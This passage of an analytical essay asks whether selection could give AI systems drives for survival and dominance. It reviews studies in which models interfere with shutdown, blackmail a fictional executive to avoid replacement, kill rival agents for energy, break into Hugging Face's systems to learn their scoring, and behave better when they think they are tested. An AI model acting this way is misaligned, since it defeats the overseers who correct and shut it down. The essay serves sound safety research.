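These precedents are encouraging, but a plane crash is hard to miss and the airline bears much of the cost. An AI system's tendency to mislead users could go unnoticed for a long time while it earned its maker money. Boudry and Friederich point out that AI has many more uses than a reactor and that engineers understand it much less well. They answer that people successfully bred animals and plants for thousands of years without understanding genetics. They also warn that a domesticated AI system isn't necessarily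 safe, since an army could breed one to kill.

An AI system that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich find this argument close to circular, because a system would have to be selfish already to have a reason to hide it. That is a good reply to the idea that scheming explains where the selfishness came from. But badly behaved systems can also survive selection without scheming. If some systems happen to behave badly only in situations the developers never test, the developers will keep them along with the harmless ones.

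Boudry and Friederich conclude that many generations of selection could give AI systems a drive to survive and dominate if the systems went feral, copying themselves and competing for computing power without human supervision. Such systems might then resist anyone who tried to switch them off. Zador and LeCun's premise that AI never went through natural selection would no longer be true of them. However, Boudry and Friederich doubt that a very intelligent AI would leave its own evolution to chance when it could design its successors.

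### Breeders and ecosystems

The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels address the question in *Evolvable AI*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in April 2026. They use the term "evolvable AI" for AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution, and they think it may soon emerge. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without anyone setting the criteria.

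Breeding AI systems is already common. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* mentions Promptbreeder, one of several systems the paper covers. Promptbreeder improves the instructions given to a language model by repeatedly varying them and keeping the best. The Darwin Gödel Machine is more ambitious, with a coding agent that produces altered versions of itself. The paper treats it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, objects that people still chose the coding tests that determine which versions reproduce.

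The best example of free evolution is Tierra, a simulated world from the early 1990s in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites soon appeared, and then parasites of the parasites. Nobody had programmed these strategies, and the programs were not intelligent. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the similar example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the behaviour of mammals without having a brain. Selection can produce competitors with hardly any intelligence, so if an evolved AI were dangerous, that would not be evidence that its intelligence caused the danger.

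Müller and colleagues doubt that the comparison with domestic animals is as reassuring as it sounds. Farmers bred cattle for milk and sheep for wool, traits that did not affect whether people could control them. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which is the advantage that lets people control animals. Boudry replies that chess computers have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. That is true, but a chess program knows nothing about its operators, and none of its moves would affect them. A coding agent has much more information about its operators and many more ways to affect them. Boudry is right that ability does not bring a wish to escape, but if a system had such a wish, greater intelligence would make it harder to contain, as his opponents argue.

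Müller and colleagues also disagree with Boudry about what happens when nobody controls the breeding of AI as a whole. Anyone can download and modify an openly released model, and a platform may favour whatever version keeps people clicking, even if the original developer selected for docility. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry answers that thousands of farmers with different tastes produced medieval crops and dogs, and that many breeders with different aims should likewise produce many kinds of AI. On his view, an AI bred to be addictive does harm because of what its makers want, as cigarettes do.

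The disagreement continued in the journal in July 2026. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that even careful breeders can judge a complex system only by its outward behaviour, which makes rare failures hard to find. Suppose a system does something disastrous once in 10,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks has less than a 10% chance of catching it, while a million tasks in ordinary use would produce about a hundred disasters. Boudry again answers that dog breeders, too, could judge only by outward behaviour. But a dog that bites once in 10,000 encounters hurts one person at a time, whereas copies of one AI system may all share the same fault.

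If AI systems ever started copying themselves freely, attempts to remove them could make matters worse. Suppose there are 10,000 copies, ten of which can evade removal, and each clean-up eliminates 99% of the others. After one clean-up, about 100 ordinary copies remain, and the evaders' share of the population has risen from 0.1% to 9%. After a second, it is about 91%. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in the same way. Boudry accepts this and expects feral AI to appear at some point, by accident or malice. He thinks the result would resemble the long struggle against computer viruses, which neither side has permanently won. A reader of his essay added that feral dogs, unlike wolves, keep much of the friendliness that people bred into their ancestors.

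Researchers disagree about how close such a situation is. Müller and colleagues cite two recent studies in which AI systems copied themselves, in one case without an explicit instruction to do so. They say that this is not yet a result of evolution. The studies show that AI systems are able to copy themselves, which a system might do because it helps with the task it was given. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) accepts the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but calls for measurable thresholds, so that regulators could tell when a system has become capable of evolving. Everyone in this exchange agrees that people should prevent unsupervised evolution, and nobody claims that the AI systems of 2026 got a drive for dominance that way.

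### What happened when a market selected language models

Most of this debate relies on analogy, but *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment. It used populations of twenty agents that answered arithmetic questions, such as finding the difference between two products of five-digit numbers. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one whose prompt was an altered copy of a successful agent's prompt.

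In one market, agents were fined 500 for each wrong answer. The first agents were right 37% of the time, which meant an average loss of 215 a round. To break even, an agent had to be right 80% of the time. In the other market, agents weren't fined for mistakes but paid 1 for each token of output, so an agent lost money if it used more than 100 tokens. A neutral condition had no money, and agents were removed and copied at random. The researchers ran each condition ten times, for 25 rounds each time.

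| Condition | Correct answers, first to last round | Tokens used, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge for each token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The neutral condition matters because having a model rewrite the prompts might have led to longer, more careful answers regardless of what the market rewarded. The changes in that condition were in that direction but were not statistically significant. By comparing the markets with the neutral condition, Pilgrim and colleagues could attribute three of the four changes to selection, all except the rise in tokens where mistakes brought fines.

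Accuracy collapsed in the second market, even though agents were not paid to be wrong, because agents that write less also calculate less carefully. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between tokens and accuracy was 0.82. No agent planned the change. The agents did not know the payment rules, received no feedback and remembered nothing from earlier rounds.

This gives some support to Hendrycks's side, because it shows that people who select for one trait can get another they never asked for. The comparison with dogs tends to hide this. If agents that persist at difficult tasks also tended to resist interruption, customers who kept choosing the most persistent ones would spread both traits. But linked traits can also be welcome, like the tame foxes' skill with gestures. The experiment doesn't show which links exist among the traits that matter here. It did not measure dominance or self-preservation,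 and the researchers chose arithmetic because they already knew that working longer improves it.

Results can also depend on the model an experiment starts with. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents could donate to one another, and the more successful half of each generation passed advice to the next. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those built on GPT-4o. Since the study had no neutral condition without selection, some of the change may have come from how each model rewrites strategies.

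### Four explanations for a model that resists

Researchers have also looked for self-preservation and power seeking in current models. A model that prevents someone from switching it off may value staying in operation as a final goal, or as an instrumental goal that helps it finish its work. It may also be imitating fictional machines that face shutdown, or responding to something in the prompt, such as an instruction that it took to forbid stopping. Experimenters can try to distinguish these explanations by changing the situation.

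| Explanation | What should happen when the situation changes |
|---|---|
| Final goal | The model still resists when staying on no longer helps its task, however the situation is described |
| Instrumental goal | It stops resisting when staying on no longer helps |
| Imitation of human text | It resists more when the situation resembles a familiar story |
| Effect of the prompt | It stops resisting when the instructions are clear |

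More than one explanation can be true of the same behaviour. A model might learn from stories that shutdown is something to avoid, and then avoid it in a wide range of situations.

### Models that would not be switched off

In *Shutdown resistance in large language models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) of Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI, tested whether models would interfere with a shutdown. They gave models a series of simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down, which would leave the rest unsolved. In an early round, OpenAI's model o3 interfered in 79 of 100 runs when the prompt did not mention allowing the shutdown, and in 7 when the prompt told it to allow the shutdown. In the larger study, which also covered GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, the rate reached 97% in some cases, despite an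 explicit instruction not to interfere.

The difference between 79 and 7 shows how much the prompt mattered. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, argued in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* that the models faced two conflicting orders, to finish the problems and to permit the shutdown. When they told the models that the shutdown took priority, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and a smaller OpenAI model all stopped interfering. If the interference came from a drive for survival, that drive would have to be very weak, because clarifying the instructions was enough to overcome it.

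Ambiguity does not fully explain the resistance to shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues found that models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, even though developers train models to give the system prompt more weight. Models also resisted more when the wording suggested that their survival was at stake. Imitation could explain this effect of the wording, but a model that valued its survival would also react to it.

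An instrumental goal explains the model's interference with shutdown quite well, since a model that has shut down can't solve any more problems. Researchers could test this explanation by announcing a shutdown that comes only after the last problem. If the model interfered even then, finishing the problems could not be the reason.

Training may also have given models a habit of removing obstacles, which would be simpler than a goal. Developers reward models for completing mathematics and programming tasks, which often means getting past an obstacle. A model that interfered with a pointless shutdown might, like Bouton's lever-pressing rats, be acting out of habit, with no present use for the result.

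### Blackmail in an invented company

In Anthropic's best-known test, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave 16 models from several developers the job of handling email at a fictional company. In the main scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair, which it could threaten to expose. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

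The controls are more informative than these rates. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and any conflict between the company's plans and the model's assigned goal, no model resorted to blackmail, so the information about the affair was not enough to provoke it. In another version, which is close to the test of the free loaves, the replacement would pursue the same goal, so the model did not need to stay for its work to continue. Some models still resorted to blackmail, which is evidence against the idea that they tried to avoid replacement only to protect their assigned goal.

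Imitation can explain this result without assuming that survival was a final goal. An executive with a secret, a deadline that afternoon and an assistant who finds the evidence make up the plot of a thriller, and a reader would expect the assistant to use the evidence. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that placing so much important information close together might have made the scenario artificial. Boudry explains apparent deception in general as imitation, comparing it to a model that professes undying love when someone puts it in a romance.

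One result complicates that comparison. When the researchers had Claude Opus 4 consider whether it was being tested, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test. If the model had only been playing a part, we might expect it to blackmail more often when it treated the scenario as fictional. But models also learn to behave well in tests, which would produce the same difference. A model's statements about its situation also may not match what determines its behaviour.

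The blackmail test is mainly evidence against a purely instrumental explanation. It does little to show whether a model has survival as a final goal or is imitating familiar stories. Researchers could test this with situations that threaten the model's survival just as much but don't resemble a familiar story, such as a routine administrative change that would end its operation. A model with survival as a final goal should resist that change just as strongly.

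### A struggle for food in a simulated world

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents run by language models in a simulation closer to the contests that evolutionary theory describes. Each agent used up energy and died when it had none left. Agents could gather energy, share it, reproduce or attack one another. When energy was plentiful, they shared it and reproduced without being told to. When energy was extremely scarce, agents based on several models killed others for their energy, and the attack rate rose above 80% in the strongest models.

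Comparing plenty with scarcity is a useful control because agents that valued dominance for its own sake should have attacked in both. These agents attacked mainly when food was most valuable to them. The Hawk-Dove formula similarly predicts more fighting over a more valuable prize. The agents therefore seem to have attacked more to get energy than to rank above others. Their behaviour still counts as dominance, since they took resources by force.

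The researchers also told agents to fetch treasure. All of them complied when the path was safe, but as few as 33% did when it crossed a lethal zone. This seems to show agents putting survival before an order, but an agent that expected to die before reaching the treasure had no reason to set out, even if it cared only about the treasure. Replacing the lethal zone with a poison that took effect only after the agent delivered the treasure would distinguish the two explanations.

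Imitation is a serious possibility here too. People have written a great deal about games in which characters starve, fight and reproduce, and a model trained on that writing can play such a game. The set-up also included attack among a few possible actions. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that training on human text gave the models general rules of thumb that favour survival. If so, the models have acquired something from us that works a little like a drive, as Heylighen's account of language models suggests they would. But an agent that seeks energy in a game when told it will die without it may not seek energy outside the game.

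### Agents that wanted to know how they were being scored

These three experiments used invented settings, but in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning. In its report, published in August 2026, METR judged that the agents' main goal seemed to be to understand how their test was scored.

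If METR is right, the motive had little to do with survival, and the incident is poor evidence of a drive for dominance. Understanding the scoring is a natural instrumental goal for an agent that wants a high score. The agents may have wanted the score for its own sake, because training had rewarded them for high scores, or only because the prompt had set them a test to pass. Imitation seems a weaker explanation than in the blackmail case, since fewer human stories feature such an odd ambition. The incident supports Bengio's warning more than LeCun's assurance that machines will want only what engineers hard-wire into them. It also fits Pinker's view that a mind with a different history will want different things, though that difference did not reduce the harm to the people at Hugging Face.

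### What behaviour cannot reveal about motive

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Some of the ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes and read human intentions into the apes' behaviour, and studies with better controls later produced disappointing results. The comparison fits reports of a single model that pleaded for its life. It applies less to experiments that run a scenario hundreds of times with and without a threat to the model. Even these experiments establish what makes a behaviour more common without establishing what the model wants.

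Language models seem easier to study than apes in one respect, because many of them write out their reasoning before they act. But Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) that this record is incomplete. When hints added to questions changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers, the model mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Written reasoning therefore may not show whether a model is acting to protect itself, since the model could write "I must protect myself" as part of a story or act on that motive without mentioning it.

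Good behaviour is just as hard to interpret. A model that lets people switch it off may have no drive to survive, or it may have learned to obey in situations that look like tests. If it did have such a drive and expected developers to retrain it for resisting, it would have a reason to comply for now. Drea and Wallen could find out what their low-ranking monkeys knew by testing them away from the dominant ones, but researchers can't be as sure that a model believes it is unobserved.

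Some motives also lead to the same behaviour in nearly every situation. An agent that values staying in operation for its own sake will avoid shutdown whenever it can, and so will an agent that cares only about its tasks but always expects another one. The two would behave differently only if no further task could ever come and the second agent believed this.
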